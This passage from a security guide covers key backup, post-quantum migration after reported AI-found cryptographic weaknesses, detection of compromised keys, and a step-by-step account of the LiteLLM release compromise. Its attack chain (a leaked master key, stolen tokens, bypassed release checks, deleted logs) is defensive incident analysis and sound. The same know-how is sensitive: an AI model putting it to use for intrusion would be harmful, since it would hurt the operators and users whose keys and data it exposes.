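A spare copy of a key protects the owner if the original is lost, but it also gives thieves another copy to steal. Control CEK-20 in the AI Controls Matrix requires organisations to weigh the risk to continuity of operations against the risk of exposing the key and the data it protects. It leaves the number of copies to the operator. The Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers to document their recovery plans, let only authorised staff start a recovery and log each recovery.

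Suppose each complete copy of the key faces the same yearly risks as in the earlier split-key example, a 5% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft, independently of the other copies. With n copies, the owner loses the key only if all of them are lost, which happens with probability 0.05ⁿ. A thief needs just one copy, and the probability of stealing at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Owner loses the key | Thief gets the key |
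|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% |
| Two copies | 0.25% | 2% |
| Three copies | 0.01% | 3% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.12% | 0.001% |

The second copy reduces the chance of loss by 4.75 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about 1 point, so it is worth having unless a theft would cost nearly five times as much as a loss. The third reduces the chance of loss by only 0.24 points for about the same increase in the chance of theft, so it is worth having only if a loss would cost over four times as much as a theft. A split key is less likely to be lost or stolen than two full copies, but it is slow to use and, as the AWS rules show, may not open data that a cloud key service encrypted.

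The example service can avoid that problem by wrapping each data key twice, once under the everyday wrapping key and once under an independent recovery key. The recovery key should be a public-key pair. Servers need only the public key to wrap new data keys, so the private key can stay offline, split among five people. The second set of wrapped keys takes only a few megabytes for 10,000 customers. If an intruder destroys the everyday key, the operator can recover the data keys and wrap them under a new everyday key without moving the 5 PB of data.

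Each customer needs a separate recovery key, because the operator has to destroy it when the customer leaves. Hidden copies of the key can survive that deletion. For example, AWS does not remove deleted keys from the backups of customers' own hardware security modules, so customers have to find and delete those backups.

Double wrapping does not help if the files themselves are damaged, as in the Codefinger attacks. To recover from such damage, the service needs a second copy of the files in an account that its everyday administrators can't change. The table compares this and the other protections.

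| Protection | Outages it helps with | Where it fails | What it offers an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split backup of a key | Loss or deletion of the key | Damaged files; some cloud ciphertexts | Very little, unless several shares are kept together |
| Separate administrators | Deletion or lockout through one stolen account | Faults in the key service; expired certificates | No extra copy of a key |
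| Backup files under independent keys | Deletion, lockout and files encrypted by an intruder | Short failures, because restoring takes too long | A second copy of the data and another key that opens it |
| Data keys kept in memory | Short failures of the key service | Restarts and long failures | More readable keys on each server |
| Spending caps | Runaway use of a stolen credential | Theft or deletion of encryption keys | A way to stop a program by reaching its cap |

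The example service should start with separate administrators and per-key caps, which add no copies of any key. It should then add double wrapping, and after that the second copy of the files. Restoring all 5 PB over one 10-gigabit link would take 46 days, so the operator needs more links or has to decide in advance whose data to restore first.

The operator should rehearse a recovery at least once a year. In a test copy of the service, staff disable the everyday wrapping key, bring together three holders of the recovery key, and time how long it takes to start a model server and open a customer's file. They should use files encrypted that week. If someone has replaced or lost the recovery key, older files may still open even though the servers are wrapping new data keys under a public key that no longer has a matching private key.

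## Preparing for an encryption algorithm to be broken

A private key stays secret only because nobody knows a fast way to work it out from the public key. If someone finds one, attackers can calculate any private key that relies on the same algorithm without stealing it, even if it is stored in a hardware security module. Rotation does not help, because attackers can calculate the new key too, so the owner has to switch to a different algorithm.

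In the earlier toy example of a TLS connection, an attacker who eavesdrops sees p = 23, g = 5 and A = 17. Trying each exponent in turn soon gives 5^7 mod 23 = 17, so the customer's secret number is 7 and the shared secret is 14. Real numbers are far too large for this search, but the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2022) warned that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key systems now in use. In December 2026, AI companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses of their own.

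### The December 2026 announcements

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs would not remove them.

The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had expected to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

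The NSA had referred to the same discoveries on 2 December. Its advice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

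The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

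Anthropic had also published a separate result on 30 November, about the lattice problems that some of the new standards rely on. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this result suggests the mathematical foundations of two post-quantum algorithms may be weaker than expected, but not by enough to stop using them. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's reported results and remains confident in its standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this assurance seems to cover only the published work. The assurance about the secret findings comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, although the NSA, which knows the details, recommends NIST's standards.

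Johnson reports that, as of 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the secret findings weaken the affected algorithms or break them completely. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA was also considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research, including security clearances for sensitive work. Such rules might delay the next discovery or its publication, but they would not fix an algorithm that is already weak.

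### Which keys are exposed

The table sorts the example service's keys by the kind of algorithm that protects them.

| Use | Kind of algorithm | What an attacker could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to customers and to the key management service | Public-key agreement | Read recorded traffic, including data keys on their way to servers |
| TLS certificates | Public-key signature | Impersonate the service |
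| Login tokens and software releases | Public-key signature | Log in as any user, or pass off an altered program as genuine |
| Attestation | Public-key signature | Obtain the weight key with a forged attestation |
| Offline recovery keys, and data keys sent to an enclave | Public-key encryption | Recover any data key whose encrypted copy they have |
| Stored weights, customer files and backups; everyday wrapping keys | Symmetric encryption | Read any ciphertext they have copied |

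Quantum computers are a known threat to the public-key methods in the first five rows. The joint statement does not specify which of these methods, if any, the new findings affect. Operators should plan to replace them all, since the quantum threat already makes that necessary.

Neither the companies nor the US agencies have said publicly whether the weaknesses extend to symmetric ciphers, though the replacements officials recommend are all public-key methods. The best known general quantum attack would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key, which is far more than is feasible.

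Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a better attack, found with AI, on a version of AES with fewer rounds, the repeated steps that scramble each block. The attack applies to a seven-round version of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has 14, so this attack does not decrypt the example service's files. Nothing published so far justifies re-encrypting 5 PB, but the operator should replace any remaining 128-bit keys with 256-bit ones.

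### Recording traffic now to decrypt it later

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic today and keep it until someone breaks the algorithm:

1. The attacker taps a network link and records whole connections, including the opening messages in which the two sides agree on a key.
2. They store the recordings, possibly for years.
3. Once they can break the key agreement, they calculate the secret number behind each connection, derive its session key and decrypt the traffic.

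Forward secrecy does not prevent this, because it protects old connections only while the key agreement is secure. Storage is also cheap, since at 4 KB of text per session, a year of the example service's answers comes to about 15 TB, which fits on one large hard drive.

The NSA warned in its December advice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in this way. The advice does not mention AI services, but customers' conversations with these services include medical and legal matters that stay sensitive for decades.

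Breaking each connection may take a lot of computing, and a year of traffic contains up to 3.65 billion sessions, so an attacker would start with the most valuable ones. Connections between the key management service and the model servers carry the data key for the weights. An attacker who also has the encrypted file could decrypt all 2 TB by breaking just one of them. These connections are harder to record if they stay inside one data centre, but the operator should upgrade them as early as the public ones.

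### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for deciding when to switch. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch and z the years the old algorithm will hold. The data is at risk if

x + y > z

The time needed to switch matters because the service keeps sending data under the old algorithm until the switch is complete. Suppose the switch takes one year and the old algorithm remains unbroken for five years.

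| Data | x | y | x + y | Result if z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | Safe, with 2 years to spare |
| Medical conversations | 30 | 1 | 31 | At risk for up to 26 years |

A medical conversation sent at the end of the first year has to stay secret until year 31. Anyone who recorded it can read it from year 5, which leaves it exposed for 26 years. Switching algorithms faster cannot protect conversations that attackers have already recorded, but it reduces how many more they can record. Each month of delay lets them record about 300 million more sessions.

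The result for the weights depends heavily on z. If the algorithm holds for only two years, 3 > 2 and the weights are also at risk. After the December announcements, nobody outside the small group that knows the details can estimate z well, so an operator should try several values. Medical conversations need protection first whichever value is used.

Signatures need a different test, because an attacker cannot forge them until the algorithm is broken and gains nothing by recording data beforehand. The operator only has to finish switching before the algorithm fails (y < z). If the algorithm holds for five years, a one-year switch passes easily, but a processor that has a built-in signing key and will stay in service for six years fails, because its key cannot change until someone replaces the processor.

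### The new standards and why to combine them with the old

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). The sizes below are for commonly used versions.

| Standard | Purpose | Size compared with a common older method |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Agreeing on a shared key | Public key of 1,184 bytes instead of 32 |
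| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Signatures for general use | Signature of 3,309 bytes instead of 64 |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Slower signatures that do not depend on lattice problems | Signature of at least 7,856 bytes instead of 64 |

With ML-KEM, the customer's computer sends the server a new public key. The server uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends back the result, which only the customer's computer can decrypt. Both sides then derive their session key from the secret.

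The new algorithms have been studied for fewer years than the old ones. Anthropic's July research also weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard, after about 60 hours of work by an AI model. HAWK was not in use, but someone could find a similar weakness in a standard that is.

A hybrid protects against a failure of either algorithm. The two computers run an old key agreement and ML-KEM side by side, then combine the results:

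K = H(S_old, S_new)

Here H is a one-way function, and an attacker needs both secrets to calculate the session key K. Suppose the old method has a 10% chance of failing within a decade and ML-KEM has a 5% chance. If the failures were independent, the chance that both would fail is 0.5%. Independence is more plausible because the two methods rely on different mathematics, but the same AI models can search both for weaknesses, so the real figure is probably higher.

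A hybrid key exchange adds only about 2.3 KB to each new connection. For 10 million connections a day, that is 23 GB, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in 18 seconds.

Hybrid signatures need more care, because the program that checks them has to require both signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one, an attacker only has to forge the weaker one.

### The order of the switch

The operator's key inventory should already list each key's algorithm. The operator should add how many years the protected data must stay secret and who can change the algorithm, which is often a supplier. The inventory should also cover keys inside purchased products, and the operator should ask each supplier when it will change the algorithm.

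**Connections** come next because recordings of encrypted traffic accumulate every day. The operator turns on hybrid key agreement at the public address and on the links to the key management service, starting with a few servers. Hybrid key agreement makes the opening message larger, so it may no longer fit in one network packet, and some old equipment drops such connections. Customers' software must also support the new method, though much of it already does. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

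A server that supports hybrids usually still accepts the old method from customers who have not upgraded, and an attacker can record those connections. The operator should track what share of connections use the hybrid and set a date for refusing the rest. After that date, an auditor can try to connect with only the old method and confirm that the server refuses.

**Key wrapping.** The operator can keep the everyday wrapping keys because they are symmetric. The recovery keys are public-key pairs, so the operator creates new ones with a hybrid method and wraps every data key again. Anyone who copied the old wrapped keys can still unwrap the same data keys once the old algorithm is broken, so the operator should also re-encrypt long-lived data, such as medical conversations, under new data keys. Re-encryption takes about 15 minutes per customer, so 100 clinics would take roughly a day. The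 key management service also needs a hybrid method for sending data keys to enclaves.

The operator controls both the login service and the programs that check its tokens, so it can replace token signatures without waiting for anyone else. But an ML-DSA signature takes up about 4,400 characters in a typical web token, and some servers reject requests with headers longer than 8,000 characters. The operator can't replace the signatures on public TLS certificates until certificate authorities and browsers support the new ones. In each case, the operator must then remove the old public key from every program that trusts it. After that, those programs should reject a test token signed with the old algorithm.

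Some signing and verification keys, including those used for attestation and for checking a computer's startup software, are fixed in a chip during manufacture. The operator can replace them only by buying new hardware, so this step finishes last and purchasing decisions have to start now. New contracts should require post-quantum signatures or a way to add them. If the attestation algorithm is broken before the hardware is replaced, a list of approved processors will not stop an attacker who can forge any processor's signature. The operator would have to stop relying on attestation and depend on network restrictions, release quotas and human approval until the new machines arrive.

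### Deadlines and the risk of rushing

| Who set it | Deadline |
|---|---|
| NSA, for national security systems | New purchases must meet its updated requirements from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| NCSC | Highest-priority systems by the end of 2030 |
| NIST | Old public-key methods disallowed after 2035 |

NIST's date comes from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the report also gives federal milestones of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. These dates may already be outdated because, according to Soghoian, NIST said on 3 December that it would soon release a faster timetable. The NCSC has kept its deadline, which Whitehouse stressed is not optional.

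Soghoian warns that a rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. The concern is reasonable, since a mistake in the login or key management service could lock out all 10,000 customers. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. For the example service, this means upgrading connections within weeks and testing the signature changes over the rest of the year.

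The operator may have to switch again if one of the new algorithms is broken. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends preparing for this as part of the same project. Each encrypted file and token should carry a label naming its algorithm, and programs should read their list of permitted algorithms from a central setting. The operator can test this once a year by disabling one algorithm in a complete test copy of the service and timing how long it takes to get everything working with another.

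## Detecting a compromised key and responding in the right order

New algorithms stop attackers from calculating keys, but not from copying or misusing them. The damage from a compromised key depends on how soon the operator notices and whether its staff finish every step of the response.

### Signals in the logs

The key management, storage and login services each keep a log. The table lists signs of trouble that the example service could look for in these logs.

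| Signal | Example | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual decrypt calls | An application server unwraps 3,000 customers' keys in an hour instead of its usual 200 | The server has taken over from one that failed |
| Use from a new place | A model server's token arrives from outside the data centre | A network change |
| Bulk reads of ciphertext | A program reads all 2 TB of encrypted weights when no server is starting | A new backup schedule |
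| Refused requests | The backup program asks to decrypt, which it may not do | A mistake in its settings |
| Policy changes | Someone gives a new caller permission to decrypt, or turns off logging | Planned maintenance |
| Use of a decoy credential | Someone logs in with a password that no program uses | A colleague's secret scanner has tested it |

How useful an alert is depends on how often the key is used. Suppose a rule wrongly flags one decrypt call in 1,000. Model servers make about 57 calls a day, so the rule raises a false alarm every two or three weeks, and someone can investigate each one. Application servers that keep each customer's key for an hour may make 240,000 calls a day, which would produce 240 false alarms daily. For those keys, counting the customers whose data each server unlocks per hour works better. Staff who see constant false alarms stop reading them, which is partly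 why METR took three weeks to notice its stolen API key.

Combining logs also helps. A full read of the weight file followed by an unwrap request is a strong warning if no restart was due, but the two events usually appear in separate logs and neither looks alarming alone.

### Copied keys and decoys

A key management log with no suspicious entries is weak evidence that a key is safe. The service can log only the requests it receives, and a thief with a copied key can decrypt files offline without sending any. If the thief got a data key by asking the service to unwrap it, the log has one entry for that request and none for the files decrypted later. If malware copied the key from a server's memory, there may be no entry at all.

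A stolen signing key is easier to detect than a stolen encryption key, because the thief has to present each forged token to a service that can log it. To detect a stolen encryption key, the operator has to watch for what the thief does before or after decrypting.

Decoy credentials can reveal some of this activity. Dragos planted them in prompts to test AI providers, and an operator can plant them in its own systems:

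1. Create a working credential for an empty account with no useful permissions.
2. Put it where a thief would look, such as a settings file, a build server or a staff password vault.
3. Use a different decoy in each place and record where it is.
4. Send an alert to the staff on call whenever anyone uses it, and test the alert every few months.

A decoy password stored only in an encrypted backup can reveal that someone decrypted the backup offline. If someone tries the password, they have read the backup's contents, so either they have its key or someone decrypted it for them.

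A decoy credential triggers an alert only if the thief tries it. If a thief finds ten credentials, two of them decoys, and tries three at random, the chance of trying at least one decoy is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or about 53%. A thief who tries all ten will trigger an alert, but one who only wants the weights may never try a decoy.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other programs call more than 100 AI models. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that a LiteLLM server keeps its owner's keys for these models in one database, so a single break-in can expose them all. In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the program through LiteLLM's own release system.

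In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026), two of the company's employees, traced the attack to a key that had leaked in May. The table combines their account with the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What could have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key | **Revoking the master key, which would have blocked this route entirely** |
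| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the system and copied a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account | A token limited to the system's own task |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker ran programs in the build system that sent out two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those runs | An alert on deleted records |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrode the release system's protections and made it fetch code from a lookalike repository | An alert on policy changes, followed by immediate revocation |
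| 11:39–11:46 | The release system published version 1.107.0 | For users, a delay before adopting new releases |
| 11:53 | The attacker deleted the records of the release | Copies of the logs in a separate account |
| 12:06 | An outside researcher reported the attack | Faster detection inside LiteLLM |
| 13:23 | PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, froze the release | An earlier report to PyPI |
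| 14:20 | LiteLLM finished removing the malicious Docker images | Someone on call with access to the Docker registry |

The master key stayed valid for 136 days between the leak and the break-in. Removing the file did not help, because anyone could already have copied the key.

The agent system needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. LiteLLM had given it the account owner's token, which had full control of every repository. The owner had already passed two-factor login when creating the token, so GitHub did not require another check before sensitive changes.

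Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so it could publish more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to notice.

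Checking the release's signature would not have helped users, because LiteLLM's own system had signed it. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably lower, since one machine can download a package many times. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

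About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could be used to run. A decoy Amazon key on an infected machine might therefore have revealed the theft the same day. Martin reports that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach as of 26 October.

LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00. It locked its public registries, removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. This broad response was right because LiteLLM was at first mistaken about how the attacker had obtained its GitHub token. According to the Korean summary, the company initially believed that the token had been found in the logs of an internet-facing server. If it had replaced only the secrets in those logs, the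 leaked master key would still have worked.

The October attack was LiteLLM's second such attack of the year. LiteLLM's *Security Update* attributes the first, in March, to Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. The company then rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The rebuilt system did not stop the October attacker, who had a valid token with permission to change its settings.

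LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and announced in November that it had switched to keyless signing for releases. The release system now gets a short-lived certificate each time it signs, instead of using a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would not have prevented the October attack, because the attacker controlled the genuine release system.

### The order of the response

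The example service could respond to a stolen key or credential in seven steps:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Stop automatic deletion and copy the logs to an account that the thief cannot reach. The LiteLLM attacker twice deleted records within minutes. Staff should also save the memory of affected servers before restarting them, and guard that copy as closely as the weights, because it may contain the data key.
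2. **Suspend or revoke.** Cut off the stolen key or credential so the thief cannot use it to get more keys or data. One person can do this while another saves the logs.
3. **Close the route.** Fix the flaw, remove the malware or delete the exposed file. The Korean summary told LiteLLM users to delete the malicious files before installing a safe version. If staff put new secrets on an infected machine, the malware can steal those too.
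4. **Replace dependent secrets.** Use the key inventory to find everything the thief could have reached. At LiteLLM, one key led to the owner's token, which led to two engineers' tokens and credentials for other systems.
5. **Re-encrypt.** Encrypt the data again under new data keys if the thief may have the old ones.
6. **Notify.** Tell customers, regulators and anyone who relies on the key. Re-encrypting all the customer data can take longer than the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator, so the first notices have to go out while that work continues.
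7. **Test.** Try the old key or credential and confirm that it fails. In May, a single login attempt with the old master key would have shown LiteLLM that it still worked.

Staff should revoke a stolen credential before they look for the flaw that exposed it, because the credential keeps working until it is revoked. They should issue replacements only after fixing the flaw, unless the service cannot run without them.

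Control CEK-13 in the AI Controls Matrix requires a process for revoking and removing keys early when someone compromises them or when their holder leaves the organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance advises model providers to make revocation immediately block access to storage and model registries. It also recommends automatic checks that reject revoked keys before anyone retrains, packages or deploys a model. These checks work only if someone has marked the key as revoked, which LiteLLM's staff never did with the master key.

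### Whether to revoke at once or watch first

Revoking a compromised key immediately can stop the service that uses it, and it also warns the intruder. Watching the intruder for a while first may reveal which other credentials they hold. At LiteLLM, for example, revoking only the owner's token would have left the attacker with two engineers' tokens.

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that the operator can still prevent by revoking, and C the cost of the interruption. Revoking at once is worthwhile if

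p × L > C

Suppose suspending a key would cost $50,000 and could prevent a $5 million loss. The operator should suspend it if the chance of a real theft is above 1%. But if the thief already has the data key and the ciphertext, suspending the wrapping key cannot prevent that loss, so the loss used in this calculation should be much smaller.

The cost of the interruption varies widely between keys in the example service.

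| What the thief may have | Effect of cutting it off | Sensible first move |
|---|---|---|
| One model server's credential | One of 400 servers cannot restart | Revoke it at once |
| Use of the weights' wrapping key | Two or three of 400 servers fail to restart each hour | Suspend the key at once |
| Use of a wrapping key for many customers | Those customers lose access to their files within an hour | Block the suspicious caller, then suspend the key if the requests continue |
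| Token-signing key | All users have to log in again | Replace it at once |
| Code-signing key | Some users' programs may stop working | Stop signing with it at once; revoke its certificate after users update, or sooner if someone misuses it |

Watching an intruder who may be able to decrypt the weights is rarely worth the risk, because copying the whole file takes only 27 minutes. Watching makes more sense when the intruder's credential cannot reach keys or readable data. The operator should decide in advance how long to watch and who can end the watch early.

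NIST's draft revision of its key management guidance supports suspending a key during an investigation, to avoid a costly replacement if the alarm proves false. But the draft also requires a suspended key to move to the compromised state when its secrecy "becomes suspect". Suspicion can therefore justify either state, so the operator has to choose its own threshold for treating a key as compromised. The draft forbids processing anything encrypted or signed during the suspension, so staff need to record exactly when the suspension began.

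Control CEK-16 requires organisations to monitor, review and approve every move of a key into or out of suspension. The Alliance recommends logging each move with an analysis of its effects. If a system suspends a key automatically at night, that analysis has to come afterwards, but a person should still approve the key's return to use.

### Why rotation and rewrapping are not enough

Suppose a thief copies a customer's wrapping key, K_w, from a poorly protected backup. The thief also copies the wrapped data key, W, which is stored beside the customer's files:

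W = E(K_w, K_d)

The thief can now calculate the data key, K_d = D(K_w, W). If the operator rotates the wrapping key, new data keys get better protection, but W still opens with the old one. If the operator also rewraps the data key under a new wrapping key, K_w′, the stored copy becomes

W′ = E(K_w′, K_d)

The thief cannot open W′ but doesn't need to, because K_d has not changed. Only re-encrypting the files under a new data key, K_d′, protects those the thief has not yet copied.

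| Action | Thief has only the wrapping key | Thief also has the wrapped data keys |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Existing wrapped keys are still at risk | No protection for existing data |
| Rewrapping | Protects the data if the operator deletes every old wrapped key, including those in backups | No protection |
| Re-encryption | Protects the data if the operator also deletes the old files | Protects files the thief has not copied, if the operator also deletes the old versions |

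Rewrapping all 10,000 customer keys takes minutes. Re-encrypting 2 TB of weights at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, and re-encrypting 5 PB at 10 GB per second takes about 5.8 days. Both speeds require faster connections than the single 10-gigabit link in the earlier estimates.

The operator should first give every customer a new data key for new files, so that the amount of exposed data stops growing. It can then re-encrypt the old files, starting with the customers whose data is most sensitive. Each customer's 0.5 TB takes about 50 seconds at 10 GB per second, so 100 clinics would take under an hour and a half.

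Closing the route first is important because a thief who can still download files at 10 gigabits per second could copy as much as 625 TB during those 5.8 days. An intruder who can still use the key management service could also unwrap the new data keys.

Two mistakes can undo the work:

- **Keeping the old versions.** If versioning is on, the stolen key still opens the old ciphertext. After checking the new files, the operator has to delete the old versions from a separate, closely guarded account, and deal with old backups too.
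- **Re-encrypting an altered file.** A thief with the data key and write access could have swapped in altered weights. Staff should compare the decrypted weights with a digest from before the theft. Otherwise, they may protect the thief's version under the new key.

The Alliance advises model providers to trigger key rotation when access patterns are unusual and to automate re-encryption along with it. If an operator's automatic response rotates only the wrapping key, the operator should not consider the incident resolved.

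None of these measures affects copies of the weights that the thief has already taken. Re-encrypting the weights is still useful if the thief has the key but may not have the file.

### What a compromised key may still do

Control CEK-19 covers compromised keys, but its wording is confusing. It allows organisations to use them "to encrypt information only in controlled circumstance", and afterwards only to decrypt. The Alliance's stricter guidance for model providers forbids encryption with a compromised key "in any context" and allows decryption only in secure environments.

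| Source | Encrypting new data | Decrypting old data |
|---|---|---|
| CEK-19 | Allowed in a controlled circumstance, then forbidden | Allowed |
| Guidance for model providers | Forbidden | Allowed in secure environments |
| NIST's draft | Forbidden | Sometimes allowed, under highly controlled conditions |

Barker's final version of the NIST guidance also limits compromised keys to processing existing data. NIST's draft applies its controlled conditions to decryption, so the wording of CEK-19 may be a drafting error. A more charitable reading is that it lets a service keep saving data briefly while staff create a new key. This exception would help the example service little, because it can create a wrapping key in minutes. The service handles more than 400,000 sessions an hour and would have to re-encrypt every conversation it saved under the old key. Operators should follow the stricter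 rule, which satisfies all three.

The operator should remove every caller's permission to encrypt or create data keys with the compromised key, and let only the recovery program decrypt. The operator should not disable the key, because cloud key services usually block decryption with a disabled key as well. Staff can check that encryption is blocked by trying to encrypt a test record.

Under NIST's draft, a signature made with a compromised key may still be useful if the signed data has a reliable timestamp or has been physically protected since before the compromise. Suppose the example service signed its weights in June and a thief copied the signing key in October. The signature alone can't prove that a file dates from June, because the thief could have signed an altered file and backdated it. To check the file, the operator needs a digest of the weights that it stored out of the thief's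 reach before October.

The draft also lists keys to destroy as soon as someone suspects a compromise, including private signature keys, which aren't needed to read old data. It allows operators to keep using data-encryption keys to decrypt existing data. Symmetric wrapping keys are in both groups, perhaps because the entries refer to different uses, and Barker and Barker may clarify this in the final version. The example service should keep a compromised wrapping key for decryption until it has re-encrypted the data.

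### A drill and the evidence to ask for

The example service should practise the whole response at least once a year, using a complete test copy with artificial customer data:

1. Without warning the staff on call, the organiser uses a decoy credential from an outside machine and times how long they take to respond.
2. The organiser tells them that a thief has one customer's wrapping key and wrapped data keys, and keeps a copy of those keys and of one encrypted file.
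3. The organiser deletes part of the original log. Staff should still be able to reconstruct the events from the protected copy.
4. Staff carry out all seven steps for that customer, including drafting the notices.
5. The organiser tries the old credential, tries to encrypt with the old wrapping key through the key service, and tries to open the new files with the old data key. All three attempts should fail.
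6. The organiser opens the file copied in step 2. This should still work, and it reminds staff that re-encryption cannot protect stolen copies.

An assessor should ask for records of the latest drill and of any real incident, with the time of each step and the name of the person responsible. Other useful evidence includes:

- **For detection:** a list of alerts from the past three months, with the outcome of each investigation, and proof that the decoys still trigger an alert.
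- **For CEK-13:** every key or credential that the operator knows has leaked, with the times of discovery, revocation and a failed test login. At LiteLLM, the entry for the master key would have had no revocation time. The assessor should check every entry, because one missed key was enough to cause that attack.
- **For CEK-16:** each suspension and return to use, with the approval, risk assessment and analysis of its effects.
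- **For CEK-19:** the permissions on each compromised key, a log of every decryption since the compromise, and a live test in which the key service refuses to encrypt with it.
- **For re-encryption:** a list of the files and backups that depended on the old key, with the date on which staff re-encrypted or deleted each one. The assessor should pick several at random, including an old backup, and try to open them with the old data key in a secure test environment.
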